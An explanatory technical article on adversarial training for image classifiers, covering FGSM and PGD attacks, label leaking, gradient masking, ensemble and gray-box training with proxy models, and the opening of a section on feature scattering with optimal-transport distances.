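# Adversarial training with feature scattering and with adversarial examples made on a proxy model

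## Evasion attacks, proxy models and adversarial training

An evasion attack changes an input at test time so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. In image classification, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Shifting each pixel by a few brightness levels, chosen jointly, is often enough to turn a correct label into a confident wrong one. Adversarial training, the best-known defence, generates such altered inputs during training and trains the model to label them correctly. Methods differ mainly in how they generate these inputs. Most use the gradients of the model being trained, while some compute the inputs on a separate model, called a proxy. Some papers use "proxy" to mean a proxy data distribution or a representative point for a class, but here it means a model. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang,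 2019) proposes feature scattering, which alters a whole batch of images at once, without using labels, so that the model's internal features for the batch move far from those for the clean batch.

### Adversarial examples and the budget

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines adversarial examples for a classifier that gives each class a score and picks the highest. If the classifier correctly assigns an image x to class y, then for a given distance measure and budget ε, an adversarial example is any valid image within distance ε of x that the classifier assigns to a different class.

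The usual distance is ℓ∞, the largest change to any single input value. Each value can then move up or down by at most ε, independently of the others, so the permitted images fill a cube centred on x with sides of length 2ε. Most of the figures below are for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 values, and ε is usually 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is 8/255 ≈ 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

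The cube is a convention for comparing defences, and real attackers need not stay inside it. Szyller and Asokan (2022) remark in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* that in practice an adversary will use whatever perturbation does the most harm.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the target model's architecture, its weights and the details of any defence, which is enough to compute gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) withhold from this attacker only the random draws that a randomised defence makes at test time.

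A transfer attacker does not have the target model's weights, so they compute adversarial examples on a proxy model and submit them to the target, hoping they work there too. The proxy might be a network of similar design trained on similar data. The attacker can also send the target many queries and train a copy on its outputs, as Szyller and Asokan describe.

A query-only attacker submits altered images, observes the model's outputs and adjusts the images, without using gradients or a proxy model. Croce and Hein include one such method, Square Attack, in their tests and allow it 5,000 queries. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes similar distinctions in its taxonomy of attacks, which has separate sections for white-box evasion, black-box evasion (where the attacker cannot see inside the model) and transferability.

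### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the classification loss, θ is the model's weights and y is the true label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each input value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, so every input value moves by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss, and the result is at a corner of the cube. The attack requires one gradient computation.

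Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The index t counts steps and α is the step size. If a step carries a value outside the cube, the projection Π puts it back on the nearest face. The search usually starts from a random point in the cube. For CIFAR-10, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8 during training, and 20 steps for its hardest test.

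### Why attacks transfer, and why they lose strength

A linear model shows both effects. Suppose its score is w·x over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a positive score means the correct class, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The white-box attacker lowers each value by 8/255 where its weight is positive and raises it by 8/255 where its weight is negative. If we ignore pixels that are already at the end of their range, each change lowers the score by about 0.00031, and all the changes together lower it by about 0.96.

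Goodfellow and colleagues give the general form of this shift as εmn, for n inputs with average weight size m. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size has very little effect because its contributions to the shift mostly cancel. The typical shift from noise is εm√n, here about 0.017.

Now suppose the attacker has only a proxy, whose weights agree in sign with the target's on 75% of the inputs. The proxy's perturbation pushes the target's score down on 2,304 values and up on the other 768. The net effect is that of 1,536 values, a shift of about 0.48, or half of what the white-box attacker gets. With a share p of signs in agreement the shift is (2p − 1)εmn, which falls to zero at p = 0.5. An image with a clean score of 0.3 falls to both attackers, and one with a score of 0.7 only to the white-box attacker.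 (With unequal weights, agreement on the large ones counts for most.)

To explain why separately trained models agree on adversarial examples, Goodfellow and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. To test this, they made adversarial digits on a deep network and gave them to a shallow softmax classifier, which is close to linear. When both models erred, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Mądry and colleagues trained two copies of a digit network from different random starts and found that their gradients for the same image were somewhat correlated.

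A linear model only roughly describes a deep network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a clean image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the FGSM direction crosses more region boundaries than a random one. A perturbation made on a proxy model can still transfer without linearity, because it only has to point in a direction that increases the target's loss overall.

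How often adversarial images fool a second model depends on the attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) took altered ImageNet photographs that fooled one Inception v3 network at ε = 16 and tested them on a second copy trained from different starting weights. The second copy was fooled by 56% of the FGSM images, 46% of those from an iterated version of FGSM, and 13% of those from an iterated attack aimed at the least likely class, although that last attack fooled its own source more than 99% of the time. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the source's weights. The iterative attack transferred better in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, where a small undefended network kept 32.9% accuracy on FGSM images from a separately trained copy but only 6.6% on PGD images from the same copy.

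### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues write the aim of adversarial training as one objective:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted perturbations, here the cube shifted to centre on zero, and δ is one perturbation from it. E is the average over images x and labels y drawn from the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the δ that makes the loss on an image as large as possible. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images.

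The trainer takes a batch, runs PGD on each image, updates the weights on the altered images with their true labels, and repeats the process with fresh perturbations against the updated model. Kurakin and colleagues instead altered only half of each batch. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies alternating between attacks and weight updates, because the gradient at the worst δ is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because the networks' loss has kinks and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the losses it reached were close together. They took this as evidence that no gradient attack would do much better than PGD, but conceded that isolated, much higher maxima might exist.

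How much training on perturbed examples improves robustness depends heavily on the choice of δ. A digit-recognition network trained by Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training on FGSM examples cut the error to 17.9%, while training on digits with random noise of the same size cut it only to 86.2%.

Other methods also change the inner step of standard adversarial training. Ensemble adversarial training, from 2017, takes some of its perturbations from other models, and feature scattering maximises a distance between sets of features instead of the loss.

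### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on FGSM images. It classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 88.7% of FGSM images at ε = 8. They argue that FGSM uses the true label to compute a simple, predictable perturbation, and that the network learns to recognise the perturbation and infer the label from it. They call this label leaking, and count a label as leaked when the model classifies an image correctly after an attack that uses the true label but incorrectly after one that does not.

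In their experiments, the effect disappeared when the attack ignored the true label. A network trained and tested on one-step attacks towards the least likely class scored 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones. Iterative attacks also removed the effect, presumably because their output is more varied. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes the first remedy, reporting leaking even when the attack had no access to true labels. It suggests that leaking occurs because one-step training can bend the loss surface until the gradients at the clean and perturbed images point in slightly opposed directions, so that a step meant to raise the loss lowers it. Zhang and Wang also doubt that aiming at another class removes leaking completely, and they present feature scattering, which uses no labels in the attack, as a way to avoid it. If one-step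 training itself causes leaking, leaving out the label may not be enough to prevent it.

### Robust accuracy and gradient masking

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a named attack. It depends on the attack as well as the model, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) notes that the worst perturbation can't be computed efficiently, so an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. The same CIFAR-10 network, trained by Mądry and colleagues, scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. A better attack could lower the figure again, as AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks from 2020, did for nearly all of the published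 models on which Croce and Hein ran it. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack succeeds, while an attacker needs only one that does.

The bound becomes especially loose when a model masks its gradients, meaning that they no longer lead an attack to adversarial examples that still exist. In a simple case from Croce and Hein, multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a large constant preserves the ranking of the classes, so its decisions and adversarial examples stay the same. But the loss on a correctly classified image becomes so close to zero that its gradient rounds to exactly zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to follow. This kind of masking doesn't stop a transfer attacker, who takes the gradient from a proxy, where it is intact, or a query-only attacker, who doesn't need one. Masking need not be deliberate, and *Gradient Masking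 and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) also uses the term for unintended loss of useful gradients.

Training on FGSM examples can cause the same problem. The table shows the accuracy of two wide CIFAR-10 networks from Mądry and colleagues at ε = 8, one trained on FGSM examples and the other on PGD examples.

| Attack | FGSM-trained | PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|
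| None (clean images) | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 95.1% | 56.1% |
| FGSM from an undefended copy | 53.7% | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps, from an undefended copy | 56.5% | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, from a copy trained the same way | 0.0% | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 0.0% | 50.0% |

The FGSM-trained network looks almost invulnerable if it is tested only with white-box FGSM, where label leaking again pushes its accuracy above its clean accuracy. The same one-step attack computed on an undefended proxy reduces its accuracy to 53.7%, and PGD reduces it to zero. Against the PGD-trained network, transferred attacks are weaker than white-box ones, as the linear example would suggest. The choice of proxy also matters a lot. Images from an undefended copy barely affect this network, so a transfer test with only that proxy would have made it look far more robust than it is.

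A white-box attacker can do anything a transfer attacker can, including training a proxy model and ignoring the target's weights, so white-box tests should give the lower accuracy. Athalye and colleagues list the opposite result as one of five signs of gradient masking. The other four are one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, random search that succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail, attacks that fall short of 100% success even with an unlimited perturbation budget, and success rates that do not rise as the budget grows. They examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, found that seven relied on masked gradients, and broke six of those completely and one partially.

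These signs need interpretation. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats high white-box accuracy with only fair black-box accuracy as a mixture of masking and real improvement. Even the undefended wide network of Mądry and colleagues was less accurate on FGSM examples made on a separately trained copy (21.3%) than on those made on the network itself (32.7%), a gap in the same direction as the FGSM-trained network's but much smaller. A defence can also pass all five checks and still owe its apparent robustness mainly to masked gradients, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues showed with a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022).

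## 2017 to 2020: training on adversarial examples made with another model

Training on one-step perturbations can fail because the network being trained also determines the perturbations. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) analysed this failure and proposed making some of the adversarial examples with other networks. Two later methods use earlier states of the same network instead. The robustness figures below come mostly from FGSM, PGD and early transfer attacks, and stronger attacks have since lowered some of them.

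### The degenerate minimum

With FGSM as the inner step, the min-max objective of adversarial training becomes

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)), y) ]

The weights θ determine both the loss on the perturbed image and, through the gradient, which perturbed image FGSM produces. Training can therefore reduce the objective in two ways. It can lower the loss throughout the cube around x, which makes the network robust. It can also bend the loss surface close to x until the gradient there no longer points towards the high-loss parts of the cube, so that FGSM returns an image with low loss. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum and argue that a flexible enough network can reach either outcome.

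Suppose an input has a single value x, and an attack can change it by up to 8. The loss is 3 at x − 8, falls steadily to 0.1 at x, and is 0.05 at x + 8. The slope at x sends FGSM left, to where the loss is 3. The model becomes robust only if training lowers the loss at x − 8. But training can also satisfy its objective by adding a small kink around x, just wide enough to make the loss rise slightly to the right. FGSM then moves to x + 8, where the loss is 0.05, while the loss at x − 8 is still 3.

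An attacker can avoid the kink by taking a random step of 4 before computing the gradient. At x − 4 the kink doesn't affect the slope, so the remaining step of 4 reaches x − 8. From x + 4 the same slope leads back to x, so this attack works half the time. Two gradient steps of 4 without the random start never work, because the first moves to x + 4 and the second returns to x. An attacker who takes the gradient from a proxy without the kink goes directly to x − 8.

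Tramèr and colleagues looked for this effect in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step attacks towards the least likely class, with budgets up to 16. On 1,000 test images, the loss after a one-step attack was 19% of the loss after an iterative attack for an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% for the one-step-trained one. For Inception ResNet v2, another ImageNet architecture, the ratio fell from 17% to 8%. The cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative perturbations (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) also fell, from 0.13 to 0.02. The one-step-trained network had larger gradients on average than the ordinary one, so a flat loss surface doesn't explain these results.

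Kurakin and colleagues had expected their network to withstand transferred attacks because it resisted one-step attacks, and iterative attacks transferred poorly. The table gives the network's error rates, which Tramèr and colleagues measured on 10,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16.

| Attack towards the least likely class | Error, ordinary Inception v3 | Error, one-step-trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
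| One step, white-box | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, from an ordinary Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two steps, white-box | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step, white-box | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The transferred attack fools the one-step-trained network more often than the white-box version of the same attack does, and an attack with a random start fools it more often than one that takes two gradient steps, as in the one-dimensional example. The network's local gradients are a worse guide to adversarial examples than a random direction.

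Images made on the one-step-trained network were also less effective against other networks. An ordinary Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the images made on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% of those made on the one-step-trained version. If training had only taught the network to resist one kind of perturbation, perturbations made on it should still have fooled other networks as often. Tramèr and colleagues compare the result to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

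### Ensemble adversarial training

One remedy is a stronger inner attack such as PGD, at several times the cost. Tramèr and colleagues instead compute some of the perturbations on networks whose weights stay fixed. For those examples the objective is

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, x + δ(φ, x, y), y) ]

where φ is the proxy's weights and δ(φ, x, y) is the perturbation that the attack computes on the proxy. θ now appears only once. Bending the loss surface around x does nothing to the proxy's gradient, which in the one-dimensional example still points to x − 8. To reduce the training loss, the network has to lower its loss at x − 8 itself.

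The trainer takes a few networks already trained on clean images and freezes them to serve as proxies. For each batch, the trainer picks one network at random from the proxies and the network in training, uses it to compute one-step perturbations, and replaces half of the images with their perturbed versions. The network in training then takes a training step on the mixed batch with the true labels. About a third of the perturbations come from the network in training when there are two proxies, and about a quarter when there are three.

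The proxies never change, so the trainer can compute their gradients for the whole training set in advance. Each batch then takes less computation on average than in ordinary one-step adversarial training. But the proxies also need training, and convergence was slower. The two Inception v3 networks needed 280 passes through the data (epochs), compared with 187 for the network of Kurakin and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues attributed this to harder examples and smaller batches.

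The method relies on transfer in two ways. A proxy's perturbation has to be close to the worst case for the network in training, and robustness to a few proxies has to carry over to the unknown network that a real attacker will use. To support the second requirement, Tramèr and colleagues borrow a result from domain adaptation, the study of models that train on one data distribution and face another. If the network is robust to attacks from its training proxies, the result bounds its error on a future transfer attack, but only if that attack is not much stronger on average than the training attacks.

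### Results on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues trained three networks. The first was an Inception v3, with an ordinary Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet v2 as proxies. The second was also an Inception v3, with the same two proxies plus an Inception ResNet v2. The third was an Inception ResNet v2, with an ordinary Inception v3 and an ordinary Inception ResNet v2 as proxies. For the transfer tests they held out three other architectures: Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2. They ran five attacks, including FGSM and PGD, on each held-out network and on all three jointly, for a total of 20 transferred attacks. The budget was 16, twice the usual figure for CIFAR-10. The last column gives the highest error rate over the 20 attacks.

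| Network and training | Clean error | One-step white-box error | Highest transferred error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, own one-step examples | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble, two proxies | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble, three proxies | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
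| Inception ResNet v2, own one-step examples | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble, two proxies | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training cut the highest error under transferred attacks by about seven points for both architectures, compared with training on the network's own examples. FGSM was the strongest of these attacks. Iterative attacks transferred less well, and attacking the three held-out networks jointly was no stronger than attacking them one at a time.

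The ensemble-trained networks did worse against one-step white-box attacks than networks trained on their own adversarial examples, because their training included fewer such perturbations. Adding a third proxy model raised their error on these attacks from 30.0% to 43.3%.

Iterative white-box attacks still succeed against models trained this way. Tramèr and colleagues report that error rates under these attacks, and under the one-step attack with a random start, are similar to those of the Inception v3 trained on one-step adversarial examples, which misclassified 58.3% of images after only two steps of an iterative attack. They argue that these attacks are useful to an attacker without the weights only if they transfer reliably, which they did not in 2017.

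Gradient masking decreased. The one-step attack now reached 13% and 18% of the iterative attack's loss on the two Inception v3 networks, up from 7%, and 14% on the Inception ResNet v2, up from 8%. Two gradient steps again beat the random start. The paper also reports how many mutually perpendicular perturbations, all aligned with the gradient, fooled each network on the same image. For budgets of 10 and above, the one-step-trained Inception v3 had none on about 80% of images, but 90 or more on most of the rest. After ensemble training, only a small fraction of images had so many. So the networks had lost much of their masking but were still vulnerable to a white-box attacker, which is consistent with training on perturbations weaker than the true worst case.

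The Inception ResNet v2 network was also entered in a competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, where rival teams' transfer attacks tested each defence. It came first of 70 entries in the first development round, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. The organisers had chosen easy images, and the network scored 97.9% on the clean versions. Accuracy varied widely between attacks. The eventual winner, another team's denoising method, also averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% on some attacks. The best worst-case accuracy in the final, 53.6%, came from a team that randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the ensemble-trained network.

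### Stronger transfer attacks

The argument that iterative attacks don't transfer soon no longer held. *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) makes them transfer better by changing how the attacker computes gradients in residual networks. These networks are chains of blocks that each add a correction f(z) to their input z. When an attacker computes the gradient backwards through the chain, each block multiplies it by 1 + f′(z). The 1 comes from the skip connection, which passes z on unchanged, and f′(z) comes from the correction. Wu and colleagues replace this factor with 1 + γf′(z), where γ is below 1, so that more of the gradient flows through the skip connections.

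They tested ten-step PGD with this change on an ordinary Inception v3 at ε = 16, with γ = 0.5. The success rate rose from 36% to 65% with DenseNet-201 as the source, and from 27% to 45% with a 152-layer ResNet. Within each family of networks, examples from sources with more skip connections generally transferred better.

In April 2020 Tramèr and colleagues added a note to their paper about a stronger attack by Wu and colleagues. It reduces the accuracy of the paper's best ImageNet network to 22% at ε = 16, compared with 73% in the paper's own tests, and no network in the paper's comparison keeps more than 22%. Tramèr and colleagues write that ensemble training still helps against the newer attacks, but that accuracy is much lower. The domain-adaptation bound does not cover this case, in which a future attack is much stronger than those used in training.

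A later result supports this. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports an iterative attack computed jointly on four ordinary networks, with momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each step. The attack succeeded against the three ensemble-trained networks 91.3%, 90.1% and 86.6% of the time. Two of the four source networks, Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2, had the same architectures as proxies used in the training, but this familiarity gave little protection against the improved attack.

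The 2020 note also says that adversarial training with multi-step attacks now works on ImageNet and supersedes ensemble training against both transferred and white-box attacks. It adds that one-step training with a random start can reach similar white-box robustness if the trainer tunes the step size and stops early. Using a proxy model is therefore one of several ways to avoid the degenerate minimum.

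### Gray-box adversarial training

Fixed proxies have to exist before training starts, and each additional one requires another training run. In *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018) instead use saved earlier states of the network being trained. The idea came from testing FGSM-trained networks on FGSM examples made at every stage of their own training. The finished networks did well on examples from their late states and badly on those from their early states. This would follow from the degenerate minimum if the early states, before masking sets in, still have useful gradients.

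The method saves a copy of the network each time the training loss has dropped by another 0.2, and stops saving once the loss is below 0.5. This spacing keeps the copies different enough to give different perturbations. Each batch then contains clean images, FGSM examples made on the current network, and FGSM examples made on one saved copy. The method cycles through the saved copies in order, switching every quarter of an epoch.

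Vivek and colleagues measure worst-case accuracy, which is the finished network's lowest accuracy on FGSM examples made with any saved state from its own training run. The table shows their results, and its ensemble rows give the range over three choices of proxies.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | CIFAR-10, ε = 16 | CIFAR-100, ε = 8 | CIFAR-100, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 12.2% | 9.3% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
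| Own FGSM examples | 56.1% | 22.9% | 44.0% | 18.6% |
| Ensemble | 54.0–56.1% | 31.0–34.8% | 35.7–37.4% | 14.3–16.0% |
| Gray-box | 79.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 67.4% |

Gray-box training leads by a wide margin, but there are good reasons to doubt that the margin reflects real robustness. Every attack in the comparison is FGSM, the attack used in training, and the models used to make the test examples are states of the same run that supplied the models for the training examples. The CIFAR-10 comparison also uses an 18-layer ResNet for gray-box training but a 34-layer one for the ensemble results.

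The CIFAR-100 figures are odd because accuracy rises from 65.4% to 67.4% when the budget doubles. An attacker with a budget of 16 can make any change that an attacker with a budget of 8 can, so true robustness cannot rise. Vivek and colleagues themselves describe higher accuracy at larger perturbations as a sign of label leaking. Their comparison includes no iterative white-box attack, so it doesn't show how much of the 79.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 would remain under one.

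### Carrying perturbations over between epochs

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, also use transfer from earlier states of the network, but mainly to save time. PGD training normally starts from the clean image in every epoch and discards the resulting perturbation. To see whether the perturbation from one epoch still works in the next, they attacked the states of a PGD-trained network from the three preceding epochs and tested the examples on its current state, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The examples kept most of their strength and transferred better than examples from networks trained the same way from other random starts.

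The ATTA method stores each perturbed image and uses it as the starting point in the next epoch. On CIFAR-10, perturbations accumulated over ten epochs, with one gradient step per epoch, gave the same attack loss as ordinary 12-step PGD. The total perturbation always stays in the cube around the clean image.

The weights change quickly early in training, so old perturbations become outdated. On CIFAR-10, ATTA therefore discards all stored perturbations every ten epochs and starts again. Training also normally shifts and flips images at random, which would misalign a stored perturbation with its image. ATTA undoes the shift or flip before storing the perturbation, then applies the next shift or flip to both the image and the perturbation. Without this alignment, the one-step version's accuracy under 20-step PGD falls from 51.0% to 42.6%.

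The table gives the main CIFAR-10 results, for a wide 34-layer residual network at ε ≈ 8.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 step | 93.2% | 22.3% | 435 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 87.5% | 47.1% | 2,027 |
| ATTA, 1 step per epoch | 85.7% | 51.0% | 134 |
| ATTA, 10 steps per epoch | 83.8% | 54.3% | 690 |

One-step ATTA beats ten-step PGD training in about a fifteenth of the time. Only part of that saving comes from reusing perturbations. With one step each, PGD training computes as many attack gradients per image and epoch as ATTA but took more than three times as long, and with ten steps each it took about three times as long. ATTA's shorter training schedule of 40 epochs probably explains this threefold difference. The remaining factor of five comes from taking one step per epoch instead of ten.

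ATTA's gain in accuracy depends on the baseline. Zheng and colleagues also combined ATTA with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. The ten-step version of this combination scored 57.3% under 20-step PGD, against 56.6% without ATTA, so the main benefit was shorter training. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of only 2, ATTA scored 43.5% under 100-step PGD. Free adversarial training, another fast method, scored 43.4% and had higher clean accuracy (64.4% against 60.7%).

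These figures come from iterative white-box attacks, so they are better evidence of robustness than the gray-box results. They are still upper bounds, and they predate AutoAttack. ATTA's perturbations also depend more on the current network than those made on a fixed proxy, because ATTA updates each stored perturbation with at least one new gradient step on that network in every epoch.

### Choosing a proxy

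A fixed proxy blocks the degenerate minimum because it doesn't change in response to the network being trained. This also means its adversarial examples don't adapt as the network changes. Images made on an undefended copy barely affected the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, so once a network is that robust, examples from a fixed, clean-trained proxy add little to its training. Updating the proxy, for example by using a recent state of the same network, keeps its examples closer to the current worst case, but the proxy can then have masked gradients too. Gray-box training limits this by keeping early states in use.

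Adding a third proxy for Inception v3 lowered the highest transferred error only from 34.0% to 33.4%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from making the adversarial examples on a model other than the one being trained, and that using a variety of proxies adds a little. They used one source model per batch, but a trainer could also compute each perturbation on several proxies jointly, as attackers do. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on the NIPS contest, explains that an example that fools every model in a group is more likely to fool another one.

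A proxy similar to the trained network gives perturbations closer to the white-box worst case, and networks from neighbouring epochs of one training run are about as similar as two networks can be. But a proxy with a different architecture better represents an attacker who knows little about the target. If the likely attackers will use public models, the trainer can use those models as proxies, as some later defences do. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary PGD examples from their eight source networks fooled the same target between 23% and 36% of the time, which suggests checking how well a proxy's examples transfer before relying on it.

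Whether the proxy should be clean-trained or robust depends on the attack. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* compares both kinds of proxy on 20-layer CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 16. The figures are the target's accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Target | FGSM, clean-trained source | FGSM, one-step-trained source | Iterative, clean-trained source | Iterative, one-step-trained source |
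|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained | 16.2% | 31.6% | 2.7% | 60.1% |
| One-step-trained | 66.7% | 82.7% | 55.8% | 28.5% |

FGSM examples are stronger when they are made on a clean-trained network, whatever the target, as one would expect if one-step training spoils the local gradient. Iterative examples transfer best between networks trained in the same way. These results are a reason to use clean-trained proxies for one-step attacks, as Tramèr and colleagues did, and adversarially trained proxies for iterative attacks.

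Cascade adversarial training first trains a defended network, then trains a second one on iterative adversarial examples made on the first and one-step examples made on the second itself. It also penalises the distance between the features of a clean image and those of its perturbed version. The paper reports better resistance to iterative attacks and worse resistance to one-step attacks. Under a strong white-box attack at ε = 0.015, or about 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, accuracy was 16%. Athalye and colleagues accept that figure as correctly measured and compare it with more than 70% for the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues at the same ε.

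## 2019: how feature scattering makes and uses training examples

Feature scattering, introduced by Zhang and Wang, computes perturbations on the network being trained, as PGD training does, without a proxy model. The attack increases a distance between the network's features for the clean and perturbed batches, rather than the classification loss. Training uses the true labels only afterwards, when the network learns to classify the perturbed images.

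### Objections to label-guided attacks

An attack that raises the classification loss pushes an image towards the decision boundary, the surface that separates its class from the others. Suppose each image is a single number, one class lies near 1, the other near −1, and the boundary is at 0. An attack that can change each number by up to 0.5 moves the classes to near 0.5 and −0.5, so the network trains on classes half as far apart as the real ones. Zhang and Wang argue that in many dimensions such attacks shrink and tilt the data manifold, the curved surface near which natural images lie, and that this hinders training. They regard label leaking as one symptom. They also object that these attacks perturb each image separately, without taking into account how the images relate to one another.

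This is an intuition, and Zhang and Wang left a rigorous analysis to later work. On the min-max view, the attack should move images towards the boundary, since the misclassified images lie beyond it. Label leaking also has simpler remedies. Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label with the network's own prediction, or pushing the network's output probabilities away from those for the clean image. One reviewer of Zhang and Wang's paper asked how PGD training without true labels would compare. Zhang and Wang replied with a version of adversarial training that aims at random classes, which scored lower than feature scattering.

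### The distance between two batches

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the clean images of a batch, x′₁, …, x′ₙ their perturbed versions, and f(x) the network's feature vector for x. For features, Zhang and Wang use the logits, the class scores that the network computes before it turns them into probabilities. The cost of matching clean image i to perturbed image j is

c(xᵢ, x′ⱼ) = 1 − f(xᵢ)·f(x′ⱼ) / (‖f(xᵢ)‖ ‖f(x′ⱼ)‖)

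The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Whatever their lengths, the cost is 0 if they point in the same direction, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. Zhang and Wang chose the cosine because it adds no tuning parameter. They describe the cosine and the use of logits as design choices that others could replace.

To turn these pairwise costs into one distance, we need to decide how much each pair counts. A transport plan T is a table of weights Tᵢⱼ, none of them negative, that spreads each clean image over the perturbed ones. Its row and column sums, called marginals, are fixed in advance:

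Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ = 1/n for every i, and Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ = 1/n for every j

Every clean image therefore gives out the same total weight, and every perturbed image receives the same total. The definition also allows unequal marginals, for cases where some images should count for more, but Zhang and Wang keep them equal. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

D = min over T of Σᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ c(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

This is an optimal transport distance, and Zhang and Wang call it the feature matching distance. The attack looks for the perturbed batch that makes it as large as possible:

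max over x′₁, …, x′ₙ of D, with each x′ᵢ inside the cube of budget ε around xᵢ

The formula contains a minimum inside a maximum. For any perturbed batch, the plan matches it to the clean batch with the smallest possible total distance, and the attack changes the images to make that minimum distance larger.

### A batch of two

Suppose a batch has two images with clean features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an attack moves these features to (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). All four vectors have length 1, so the cost of each match is 1 minus a dot product. The cost is 0.2 for matching an image to its own perturbed version and 0.4 for matching it to the other image's perturbed version. The plan with the lowest total cost gives weight ½ to each image's match with its own perturbed version, so the distance is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.2.

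If the perturbed points swap places, the distance is still 0.2, because the plan matches each clean image to the other's perturbed version. A fixed one-to-one matching, which always compares an image with its own perturbed version, would give 0.4. The table adds other cases and a uniform matching, which gives every pair the same weight.

| Features of perturbed image 1 | Features of perturbed image 2 | Fixed one-to-one | Uniform | Optimal transport |
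|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
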